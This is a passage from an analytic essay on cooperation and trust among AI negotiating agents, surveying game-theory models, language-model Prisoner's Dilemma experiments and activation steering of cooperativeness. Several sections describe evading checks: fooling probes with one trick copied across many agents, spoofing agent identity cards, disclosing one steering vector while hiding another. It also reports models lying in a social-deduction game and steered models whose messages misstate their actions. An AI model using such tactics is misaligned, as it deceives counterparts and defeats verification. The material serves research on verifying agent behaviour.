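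Checking also has a cost, which can let defectors return once they are rare. Suppose a reading costs 0.05 per deal, misses 10% of defectors and raises no false alarms. An agent that uses it saves 1 for each defector it catches, compared with cooperating blindly, so the reading is worth buying only if more than about one counterpart in 18 is a defector. Below that level, agents that skip the check earn more than those that buy it. Similarly, Friedman argues in *The Rational Bully* that if everyone were honest, it would not be worthwhile for an employer to look for liars, and a moderately competent liar could then do well. A population that relies on costly checks will probably always contain some cheats.

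### Mimics

The formula holds the miss rate fixed, but defectors gain by raising it. A cheat who learns not to blush can be trusted like someone with a conscience and still defect. Evolution shapes signals as well as the dispositions behind them, so we can't simply assume that mimicry is impossible.

Akdeniz and van Veelen concede that once committed types are established, a newcomer that only seems committed has an advantage if there is any noise. But they argue that evolution must have found some way to make commitment work, because people in experiments return money entrusted to them and reject unfair offers. There is no comparable record for AI agents. A dishonest owner could also try many versions of an agent until one passes, without waiting for evolution.

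*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models how the ability to deceive evolves together with preferences. Each individual has a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels require more resources. When two individuals meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences and can choose which move the other expects from it. If it fails, both see each other's preferences.

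Heller and Mohlin prove that mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is stable only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator, T − R, does not exceed the effective cost of deception. They define this cost as the lowest available value of k/q, where k is the payoff an agent gives up per encounter for the ability to deceive unsophisticated opponents with probability q. In a population of unsophisticated cooperators who each earn R, a newcomer with this ability defects and earns T when the deception works, and can cooperate like everyone else when it doesn't. The newcomer gains q(T − R) on average and gives up k, so deception is profitable if T − R exceeds k/q.

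The gain is 2 with the standard payoffs, so for the model to have a stable state, a trick that works half the time must subtract at least 1 from the deceiver's payoff per deal, or a third of what an honest deal earns. When T is 101, the gain is 98, and even a trick that works one time in a hundred must subtract about 1. If deception subtracts less than that, the model has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle forever between periods in which nearly everyone is naive and cooperative and periods in which deceivers and their victims coexist.

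This is worrying for software agents. In the model, each individual bears the cost of its own cunning, but an owner who finds a way to fool a probe pays for it once and can copy it into any number of agents, so the cost per deal falls towards zero. The people who maintain the probe can respond with a new one, which would produce something like the cycle that Heller and Mohlin describe.

They also found that when undeceived individuals see each other's preferences only some of the time, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is never stable, however much deception lowers the deceiver's payoff and however rarely the observation fails. This seems to contradict the accuracy formula, under which cooperation can be stable despite a fair number of errors. The results probably differ because the formula covers only newcomers that always defect, whereas Heller and Mohlin allow newcomers with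 any preferences, including some that defect only occasionally. An individual that sometimes learns nothing about its partner must accept a small risk of defection to cooperate at all. It will then also accept a partner known to defect occasionally, and that partner earns slightly more than everyone else.

A probe could have the same weakness. If it is trained only on clear cases of cooperation and defection, it may well classify an agent that cheats in one deal out of fifty as cooperative.

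### A signal that binds its sender

A selfish person can mimic a signal like a blush because blushing is separate from having a conscience, but mimicry fails if showing the signal removes the option to cheat. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, November 2026) studies a signal of this kind. In its model, people play a Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. Each person chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect. Both people see which type the other has chosen before the agents act. A selfish person can imitate a cooperative person's choice of moral AI only by giving up the chance to defect.

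The people are either selfish or conditional cooperators, and nobody can observe which. Selfish people care only about their payoffs. Conditional cooperators get enough extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation that they would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. Ao and Wu's illustration uses the standard payoffs and sets this extra satisfaction at 3. Without AI, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half the population, because otherwise each is too likely to meet a selfish person. With moral AI, some cooperation occurs whenever their share is above one sixth. Someone who uses a moral AI is certain to cooperate, so conditional cooperators can safely cooperate in return.

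Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and exploit anyone who has given up the option to defect. If 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, the model implies that 70% of them adopt moral AI. Average payoffs, leaving out the extra satisfaction, are then as follows:

| Group | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with moral AI | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperators with unconstrained AI | 1.56 |
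| Selfish people | 2.12 |
| Everyone, if moral AI did not exist | 1.00 |

Everyone is better off than before, but selfish people gain the most. Ao and Wu assume that more successful preferences gradually spread, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. When it reaches one sixth, nobody wants moral AI any more, which is why they describe the technology as self-liquidating.

The moral AI fails because it cooperates with everyone, which is the weakness of any unconditional commitment. Ao and Wu also consider a version in which people can refuse a deal after seeing the other side's AI. In one equilibrium of this version, everyone, including selfish people, uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. They all earn 3, and selfishness brings no advantage. Other equilibria still favour selfish people, so the right to refuse makes a good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee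 it.

They also tested how much the results depend on a perfect signal. If people see the other side's AI only 80% of the time, conditional cooperators stop using moral AI when their share falls to about 21%, instead of 17% with a perfect signal, because a constraint that the other side doesn't see earns no cooperation in return. If the constraint is always visible but fails 10% of the time, the cutoff drops to about 15.5%, because the user still benefits from the other side's trust and occasionally gets to defect. Owners may therefore have a reason to prefer safeguards that sometimes fail.

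The model depends on people being able to see which AI the other side is using. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, which requires each agent to publish a card with its identity, provider, version and capabilities. They acknowledge that the card does not certify how the agent will behave. A dishonest owner could publish a moral AI's card and run something else, which would make mimicry possible again.

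### Similarity as the signal

A counterpart may not need to know whether an agent is cooperative if it knows that they both make decisions in the same way. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single number can be enough for cooperation. Two owners each submit a policy, and before acting, each policy receives a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ. This requires far less transparency than program equilibrium.

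In the main example, each policy has a threshold and cooperates if the difference it observes is at or below that threshold; otherwise it defects. The observed difference is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

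Suppose both owners in the bicycle sale choose a threshold of 1. The gap is zero, the observed difference never exceeds 1, and both agents always cooperate. If the seller lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that its agent defects more often, the gap becomes 0.1. The seller's agent then defects 20% of the time, but the buyer's agent defects 10% of the time in response to the gap, and the seller's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Any such change lowers the seller's payoff, and the same is true for the buyer, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

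With the standard payoffs, where a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, the equilibrium fails because the same change to the threshold raises the seller's payoff to 3.08. For each extra defection by the seller, the buyer adds only half a defection, which is too little to deter the seller at these payoffs. A measure with less noise in the right range could restore the deterrent.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with a suitable measure of difference, this approach can support every outcome that full transparency can, including unequal ones. But the best equilibrium for the two players is unique and treats them equally if the game is symmetric, each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two players' actions, and the measure meets some intuitive conditions, such as giving its lowest readings to exact copies. A natural measure of similarity could therefore help the two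 sides settle on a deal, a problem that readable programs leave open.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium here, and learning agents tend to reach it. Randomly initialized neural networks usually ended up defecting when the researchers trained each in turn to do as well as possible against the other. Networks reached partial cooperation when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents.

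### How similar is similar enough

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, propose a simple way to calculate how similar agents must be to cooperate. If both agents are following the same strategy and one considers switching, b is the probability that the other makes the same switch. A shared strategy is a b-similarity equilibrium if neither agent expects to gain by switching, given b. When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player assumes that the other's move stays fixed, and when b is 1, the agents are exact copies and can only move together.

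Suppose both agents plan to cooperate under the standard payoffs. If one considers outright defection, it expects the other to defect too with probability b, so its expected payoff is b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5, or 5 − 4b. This is no better than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation if b is at least 1/2. The calculation is the same as the one for a checker with no false alarms, with b in place of 1 − m.

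But an agent can also defect with some small probability d. The other agent then defects with probability bd, and the first agent's expected payoff is 3 + (2 − 3b)d − bd². When d is very small, the last term is negligible, so the deviation is profitable whenever 2 − 3b is positive. Ruling out every deviation therefore requires b to be at least 2/3. When b is between 1/2 and 2/3, the gains from deviating are small. At b = 0.6, for example, an agent does best by defecting one time in six, which raises its payoff from 3 to about 3.017.

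The 2/3 is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, T − R = 2, divided by the loss to a cooperator when the other agent defects, R − S = 3. The threshold policies failed with the standard payoffs because each extra defection by one side brought only half a defection from the other, which is less than 2/3. For the fraud in which a cheat takes 100 from the victim, outright defection is the more tempting deviation, and b has to be at least 0.98.

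At least in this theory, similarity has one advantage over a reading of cooperativeness, which is that universal defection stops being stable once b exceeds 1/4. Above that threshold, an agent that considers cooperating can expect the other to cooperate often enough to make it worthwhile. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the equilibrium is a mixture of cooperation and defection. At b = 1/2, both agents cooperate two thirds of the time.

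This advantage depends on a disputed form of reasoning. In the model of Oesterheld and colleagues, an owner who changes a policy causes the other side to see a different similarity score. In Kundu and colleagues' model, the score is already fixed when the agents choose, and neither choice affects the other. An agent cooperates because its own choice is evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Evidential decision theory accepts this reasoning, but causal decision theory rejects it because defecting earns more whatever the other agent does. An agent that follows causal decision theory therefore defects even against a near copy. The score helps only if both agents reason evidentially, so each agent also needs to know how the other reasons.

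### What language models do with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models to see which way they reason. Each model played a single Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Under the theory, the switch from defection to cooperation in this game comes at 50% similarity. The prompt told the model to maximise its own points and gave a figure, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, for how similarly the other agent reasons and reaches conclusions. It also said that the other agent could see this figure. The researchers collected ten answers for each setting.

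With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, the models behaved very differently from one another:

| Model | Response to a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Sharp switch from defection to cooperation, complete between 60% and 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, Qwen 3.5 27B | Increasing cooperation, complete between 60% and 80% |
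| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaks at 70% of answers when similarity is 80%, then falls back to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every score, with a slow rise in cooperation |

In its written reasoning, GPT 5.4 mini treats the other agent as a separate decision-maker. At 100% similarity, it concludes that both agents will see that defection is the better move and defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes argues this way and sometimes calculates an expected payoff in the style of evidential decision theory. Kundu and colleagues chose models with comparable running costs, and several are smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, which may reason differently. They cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which link greater capability to more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, future agents may give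 more weight to similarity.

The models that cooperated reasoned from self-interest rather than kindness. Another model checked their reasoning for 17 types of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every score, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. The idea that similar agents will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning.

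The theory predicted several other results fairly well. When the researchers increased the benefit that a cooperator gives the other player, the predicted switching point fell to 20% or lower, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. When Gemini reasoned for longer, its gradual increase in cooperation became a sharp switch, as the theory predicts.

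Other changes that should not have mattered also affected cooperation. When the prompt described the agents as 20% different instead of 80% similar, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Cooperation also became much harder in a three-player game, where only Gemini still cooperated at high rates.

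### Acting on a signal without verifying it

In these tests, the score was just a number in the prompt. Kundu and colleagues next told five of the models where the number supposedly came from. Seven of the sources were established tests of knowledge, moral judgement, personality and similar traits, and an eighth was a set of Prisoner's Dilemmas like the one in the experiment. The last two were controls, in which the score compared random die rolls or coin tosses and so contained no information about how either agent makes decisions.

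The source of the score made surprisingly little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated on high scores from dice and coins much as they did on high scores from relevant tests. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the random scores as noise, yet when the random score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite research in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

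An agent that cooperates after seeing a score has therefore not necessarily checked anything. A score from dice is just as high for a defector as for a cooperator, though an observer who recorded only the moves might conclude that the signal had solved the trust problem. In the accuracy formula, an agent that cooperates on any high score has a miss rate of 100% against a defector who can supply one. With the standard payoffs, the defector earns 5 in every deal and the agent earns 0. Kundu and colleagues warn that without evidence about the other agent's strategic behaviour, a similarity score may be no more than a "persuasive label", and caution against relying on signals that nobody can verify.

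Letting the agents judge similarity for themselves doesn't help much. The researchers showed models each other's answers and explanations on four of the tests and asked them to rate the similarity. The ratings depended more on the model doing the rating than on the model being rated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, the models often gave different answers but still rated each other as highly similar, especially after reading each other's explanations. The models then played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1. They averaged 1.62 points when given these ratings and 1.02 when given scores based on how often their answers agreed.

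Even an accurate score can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. On the tests of moral judgement, personality and decision theory, every pair of models scored at least 62%, including the pairs with GPT 5.4 mini, which defects whatever the score. An agent that cooperates at scores of 60% or more would cooperate with GPT 5.4 mini and lose every time. To protect the agent, the score would have to measure how its counterpart decides in deals like this one, and the agent would need a way to confirm that the score belongs to the model it is facing.

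## Setting how cooperative a model is in social dilemmas

An agent's owner could set how the agent makes decisions and disclose that setting, rather than wait for a counterpart to measure it. Steering is the most direct way to try this without retraining the model. It requires access to the model's activations, which developers have for their own models but outside researchers have only for open-weight ones. The experiments on steering in social dilemmas therefore use models with 2 to 70 billion weights, which are far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

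### Building a steering vector

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a steering vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 28 layers. Their method has five steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as giving to charity and helping coworkers.
2. Qwen answered each dilemma under ten different instructions. Five told it to emphasise helping others at its own expense, and five told it to emphasise self-interest.
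3. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored less.
4. They recorded the activations at each layer while the model processed each answer, and averaged them over all the words in the answer.
5. They subtracted the selfish activations from the altruistic ones in each pair, then averaged these differences.

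If a₁ to aₙ are the averaged activations for the altruistic answers at one layer, and s₁ to sₙ are those for the selfish answers, the vector is

v = [(a₁ − s₁) + (a₂ − s₂) + … + (aₙ − sₙ)] / n.

A layer has thousands of activations, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the altruistic answer in the first pair gives (4, 1) and the selfish one gives (2, 1), for a difference of (2, 0). If the second pair's difference is (4, 2), then v, the average difference, is (3, 1). When the model later plays a game and its activations h at that layer are (1, 1), steering with a coefficient α of 2 changes them to h + αv = (1, 1) + 2 × (3, 1) = (7, 3), and the remaining layers use these new values. Sun and Zhang steered at layer 20, where the effects were most stable.

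Both answers in a pair concern the same dilemma, so the subtraction removes most of what is specific to charity or coworkers. It leaves whatever altruistic answers have in common, which can include their tone as well as their recommendations.

Researchers have not settled why adding a vector works. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on the argument that if a model's activations track the odds that a concept applies, every change that raises those odds will point in the same direction. Researchers can partly test in advance whether this holds for a given trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering succeeds more often when the differences from individual pairs point in a similar direction to their average. In the example above, (2, 0) and (4, 2) roughly agree. If the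 second difference had been (−4, 2), the average would have been (−1, 1), which points away from the first difference.

### What the altruism vector changed

Sun and Zhang tried the vector in six games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player, who cannot refuse the split. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the Trust Game, whatever the model sends is tripled, and the other player decides how much to return. In the Apology Game, the model is told that it previously cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. The other two games were a shared fishery and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

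Without steering, the model gave an average of $15 in the Dictator Game. With a steering coefficient of 3, it gave up to $55. Offers in the Ultimatum Game and payments in the Apology Game also rose, and the model cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In its explanations for the Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at a coefficient of −3 and 0.02 times at 3, while uses of "kind" rose from zero to about one per answer.

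Steering away from altruism worked much less well. Down to a coefficient of −2, the model became slightly more selfish, but below that its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games went up again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may be a separate direction inside the model rather than the opposite of altruism. They also found that the model's activations looked much the same under the selfish instructions as under no instruction, so it may have been fairly selfish to begin with. In either case, a counterpart who learns that an agent is steered at a coefficient of −4 can't conclude that it is less generous than one at −2.

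Large positive or negative coefficients also made the answers less coherent. The model sometimes gave reasons that didn't match its choice, or switched between English and Chinese, so Sun and Zhang focused on coefficients between −3 and 3. An owner therefore can't keep raising the coefficient to make an agent's cooperation more certain, because at some point the agent stops reasoning properly about the deal.

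Altruism is also not quite the trait that a promise depends on. Sun and Zhang defined it as helping others without expecting anything in return. An agent that gives a stranger $55 out of $100 is generous, but this kind of generosity extends to defectors too.

### Sounding forgiving and acting forgiving

Sun and Zhang used the same method to produce a second vector, for forgiveness. Without forgiveness, a single misunderstanding can permanently end cooperation in a longer relationship between agents. They tested the vector in eight short scenarios. In some, the model decides how much to entrust to a partner who kept everything last time, with or without an apology. In others, it continues a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma after the partner has defected, can pay $5 to take $15 from a player who took more than their share, or chooses between partners with good and bad records.

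As the steering coefficient rose, GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's answers as more forgiving in every scenario, but the model's decisions became less forgiving in the Trust Game, the punishment game and the choice of partner. For example, at high coefficients in the Trust Game, the model wrote about carefully rebuilding confidence and sent a modest sum, around $30, as a sign of trust. Without steering, it more often sympathised with the partner's difficulties and considered how much it could gain by investing.

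Sending a small sum to someone who has just cheated you is quite reasonable, but anyone who read the steered model's messages would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its actions. Steering for altruism produced a milder mismatch between messages and actions. In the Apology Game, the altruism rating tripled between coefficients of 0 and 5, while the payment rose by only half.

The way researchers built the vector may explain part of the gap. They asked for answers that emphasise forgiveness, then averaged the activations over every word of those answers, most of which are explanation rather than the decision itself. A vector made this way could easily capture how forgiving people write, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it also captures what they do with their money.

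*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with ordinary prompting across five kinds of behaviour and found that steering did best on internal dispositions. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 against 87.9 for prompting the same kind of model, whereas on imitating public figures it scored 51.4 against 89.1. Cooperativeness is a disposition, so it should be among the easier things to steer. But scores for how strongly a trait shows in a model's answers don't measure what the model does when it has something to gain. A developer who tunes a vector by asking a second model to rate the text may end up with the agent that talks about cooperation most convincingly, so they also need to count how often it makes cooperative moves.

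### Own behaviour and expectations of others

Whether an agent cooperates can also depend on what it expects from the other player. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for these expectations, using instructions telling the model to assume other people are generous or selfish, forgiving or unforgiving. They then reversed the games so that, for example, the model predicted how much the other player would give it instead of deciding how much to give.

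The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did, and more reliably in the intended direction. The two kinds of vector overlap, but the model seems to represent "I am generous" and "others are generous" at least partly separately. Sun and Zhang see this as a way to adjust an agent's cooperativeness independently of its beliefs about others.

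A counterpart therefore has to consider both how cooperative the agent is set to be and how much cooperation it is set to expect from others. If an agent cooperates only with those it expects to cooperate, its owner could steer it to be highly cooperative and still make it defect by also steering it to expect betrayal. The owner could truthfully disclose the first steering vector and leave out the second. Steering an agent to expect generosity from everyone is also risky, because such an agent is easy to exploit.

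### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

The contrasting answers used to build an altruism vector differ in many ways, and the vector can pick up all of them. A more selective method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction in activation space and level of activity. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which penalises the autoencoder both for reconstructing the activations inaccurately and for using many features at once. The second penalty encourages each feature to specialise, so that ideally one responds to legal language and another to apologies.

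A researcher labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, then steers with it. The researcher can use the feature's direction as the steering vector or, as *Steering LLMs?* does, hold the feature's activity at a fixed value whatever text the model is processing.

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, used the first method on Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model whose autoencoder has 16,384 features. The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma framed as an investment decision, where choosing "project green" means cooperating and choosing "project blue" means defecting. Each partner gets $5 if both choose green and $3 if both choose blue. If they differ, the one who chose blue gets $7 and the other gets nothing.

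Each round has four possible outcomes, so three rounds can unfold in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. Chojnacki put each of these histories into the prompt and measured the probability that the model's next word would be "blue". He did this for all 2,339 features that were active somewhere in the prompt, steering with each one in both directions, which makes almost 300,000 simulated decisions. Unsteered, the model defected about 55% of the time on average. Some of the features changed this a great deal:

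| Feature | Lowest average defection | Highest average defection |
|---|---|---|
| "Green" | 23% | 95% |
| "Blue" | 4% | 80% |
| "Sacrifice" | 22% | 69% |
| "Change" | 47% | 84% |
| "Trust" | 47% | 50% |

The feature labelled "sacrifice" responds to descriptions of sacrifice, hope and victims, and to sentences opposing violence. Adding it lowered average defection to 22%, and subtracting it raised defection to 69%.

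In the first two rows, the feature for the word "green" reduces defection almost exactly as much as the one for "sacrifice", without making the model any more cooperative. Chojnacki included the colours as a check, because a feature for "green" should make the model say "green". The feature's effect on defection would presumably vanish if the owner renamed the projects. A counterpart who sees only that defection fell to 22% can't tell which kind of feature caused it, so a convincing test would have to change the names of the moves and, preferably, the game.

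A feature can also have little effect even when its label seems relevant. Steering the "trust" feature made almost no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a similar failure in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, playing a game in which it gains by lying about which faction it belongs to. Turning features labelled as deceptive all the way down or all the way up did not stop the model from lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. Features for concrete topics may be easier to find than features for a strategy such as deception, which can take many forms.

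Chojnacki considers one feature in Llama 3 8B the most promising for alignment. It responds to phrases such as "good faith" and "bad faith", in both business and religion, and steering with it moved average defection between 47% and 75%. For nearly every history, the effect grew steadily with the coefficient. However, his main text attributes the 47% to adding the feature, while his appendix table attributes it to subtracting the feature. The discrepancy is minor in a paper, but an owner who confused the two directions would make a cooperative agent more likely to defect.

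The "sacrifice" feature had a less consistent effect. For single histories, defection often rose and fell as the coefficient increased, so a stronger setting could make the model less cooperative in a given situation. The 22% may also make the feature look somewhat more effective than it is, because Chojnacki chose the feature from thousands by its effect on the same 64 histories he used to measure it.

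Low average defection may not be what an owner should want. Tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, would defect in exactly half of the 64 histories. Even if an agent that defects only 22% of the time did so only after the partner defected, it would still cooperate after 56% of the partner's defections. The feature seems to make the model generally milder, which a defector could exploit.

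### Two experiments on the same model

Ma (2025), in *Computational Basis of LLM’s Decision Making in Social Simulation*, steered Llama-3.1-8B in a $20 Dictator Game. In the prompt, Ma gave the model a gender and an age, told it whether it would meet the recipient afterwards, and framed the decision as either giving or taking. The model calculated the final amounts correctly in 571 of 1,000 unsteered trials, and Ma analysed only those. It transferred half the money in about 65% of them and nothing in the rest.

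Ma wanted to control how much a female persona, as opposed to a male one, affects giving. He subtracted the average activations for male personas from those for female ones and removed the parts that overlapped with the other variables. He then kept only the part along a "decision" direction, which is the difference between the activations when the model gives $10 and when it gives nothing. He added this vector at each of 31 layers with 61 coefficients from −30 to 30, which made 1,891 settings, and ran 1,000 trials for each.

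The female persona had a statistically significant effect on whether the model gave anything in 320 of these settings. The effect was positive in 315 of them, including many with negative coefficients. If steering had worked as intended, positive coefficients would have increased the effect and negative ones would have reversed it, but the correlation between the coefficient and the effect across all the settings was below 0.05.

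Ma attributes this to complex interactions inside the model, but the figures are also close to what chance would produce if the steering had no effect. In the unsteered trials, a female persona raised the log odds of giving by an estimated 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.19. If the true value is 0.18 and the vector doesn't change it, repeating the experiment 1,891 times should yield about 320 significant positive results and 3 significant negative ones. Ma found 315 positive and 5 negative. The number of usable trials also varied between settings almost exactly as much as expected from chance.

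The design may explain why. The vector points towards giving and, as Ma describes the procedure, was applied in every trial, so it would push male and female personas in the same direction and leave the difference between them roughly unchanged. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that generosity can't be steered, but it does show that a vector that works can be hard to tell from one that has no effect. An owner who looked only at the 315 positive results might think the vector worked very well.

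In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got much clearer results from the same model. They compared prompts that differed in a single word, "generous" or "selfish", and used sparse autoencoders at every layer to find the features that responded to the difference. They kept only features that responded in the same direction in all nine versions of the comparison, which varied the wording and the amount of money. This left 2,048 features, and they combined 655 of them into a steering vector for each layer they steered.

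Under a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% of its money. Positive coefficients moved it towards an equal split and negative ones towards giving nothing, with no reversals. The same vector also worked in games that weren't used to build it. In the Trust Game, the model invested an average of 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% at a coefficient of 1 and 2.8% at −1. Contributions in a Public Goods game also rose and fell with the coefficient. The vector barely changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles used as a control, so it wasn't just raising every number the model produced.

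Several differences could explain why Zhang and colleagues succeeded in both directions while Sun and Zhang succeeded in only one. Zhang and colleagues selected features for consistency, steered at many layers, and used a model that already split almost equally, which left plenty of room to make it more selfish. They also calculated the average allocation from the model's next-word probabilities, without having it write out its reasons first. This measurement is precise, but it leaves out the reasoning a real agent would do about the deal, which might change its answer.

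In another of their tests, they changed only the features associated with strategy, such as those promoting words like "split" and "zero", and the allocations changed considerably. Changing the features associated with sentiment had little effect. A vector that mainly captures warmth could therefore make an agent sound kinder without changing what it does, which fits what happened with forgiveness.

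### From one game to another

An agent that negotiates for its owner will face situations that weren't used to build its steering vector. The transfer to the Trust Game is encouraging, but Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a vector that works on some inputs can fail, weaken or reverse on others (cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a reversal for a single direction in Llama-3-8B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, increasing the direction's coefficient made the model more likely to cooperate, with a correlation of 0.93 between the coefficient and the probability of cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is the cooperative choice, since both do best if both choose it. Increasing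 the coefficient made the model less likely to choose the stag, with a correlation of −0.82. In two other games, the direction gave no gradual control.

The paper treats the Stag Hunt result as evidence that the direction represents more than the word "defect", because the two games use different words. That seems right, but an owner who certified this direction as "cooperative" based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and then steered an agent with it would have made the agent less likely to join a shared project.

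The word "altruism" is no more precise. In the Ultimatum Game, a player offered a small share can be unselfish by accepting it or fair-minded by refusing it. When Zhang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards generosity, it demanded a larger minimum share. But Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, counted accepting an offer as altruistic, but not rejecting it. Two owners could both truthfully say that they had steered their agents towards altruism, even though one agent would accept an offer that the other would reject.

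### Larger models

Fan and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, which is about nine times the size of the models in most of these experiments. They trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish its choices, and it classified 82% of new trials correctly. They then used the probe's weights as the steering direction. They also tried features from a sparse autoencoder.

Their most precise result concerns risk. The model chose between 50 tokens for certain and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or nothing. By adjusting the coefficient, they could set the smallest prize for which the model would gamble anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2. In the Ultimatum Game, where 100 tokens were at stake, they could move the smallest offer the model would accept between 30 and 60, though the effect levelled off at strong settings. Too much steering again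 produced nonsense.

This is the best evidence so far that steering can adjust a larger model's behavior by a calibrated amount. Steering is better suited to deals that set a threshold, such as a minimum acceptable offer, because an error of a few tokens changes little. It is less suited to keeping a promise in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the model chooses between two actions and can't be off by a small amount.

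Steering was also not clearly better than a good prompt. When Fan and colleagues prompted the model to be "barely" risk-taking, its behavior didn't change, but when they changed the word to "slightly", it gambled at very poor odds. Worked examples didn't give gradual control over risk either. In the Ultimatum Game, however, examples with written reasoning shifted the smallest offer the model would accept from about 10 to 40 tokens. Steering may still be easier to disclose, since a vector and a coefficient are fixed numbers, while a prompt's effect depends on everything else the agent reads.

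Larger models may also need less steering towards cooperation, at least in some settings. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* tested unsteered models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The 8B model cooperated 2% of the time with one version of the prompt and about half the time with another, while three models with 32 to 72 billion weights cooperated every time with both. But most of the newer models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected essentially every time when the prompt told them to maximise their own points. The choice of model and the owner's instructions can therefore matter at least as much as any steering vector, so a counterpart who knows only the vector is missing much of what determines the agent's behaviour.

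### From an average to a single deal

Nearly all of these results are averages, whereas a promise concerns one action. Suppose the seller in the bicycle sale discloses that its steered agent defects 22% of the time. The buyer's agent intends to cooperate if it deals, and gets 1 if it walks away. With the standard payoffs, dealing earns it 0.78 × 3 = 2.34 on average, so it should accept. If the seller's agent would instead take 100 from it by defecting, leaving it with −99, dealing earns it 0.78 × 3 − 0.22 × 99, or about −19, on average. The seller's agent would then have to defect less than 2% of the time to make the deal worthwhile, and none of the steering experiments shows a rate that low across varied situations.

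The average also doesn't show which deals go wrong. If an agent's average defection rate across 64 histories is 22%, it might defect 22% of the time after every history, or always after 14 of them and never after the other 50. The buyer's agent is in only one history, and in the second case it needs to determine whether that history is one of the 14.

Even knowing the exact situation may not be enough to predict how cooperatively a model will act. In a preliminary test without steering, Chojnacki had a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, play up to 50 rounds against simulated opponents, with only a little randomness in how it chose its words. Against an opponent that always cooperated, Mixtral defected in about 20% of rounds in some games and about 80% in others, although the prompt was the same. An early random choice entered the game's history and influenced later choices. An owner could remove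 the randomness, but a slightly different message from the counterpart might have the same effect.

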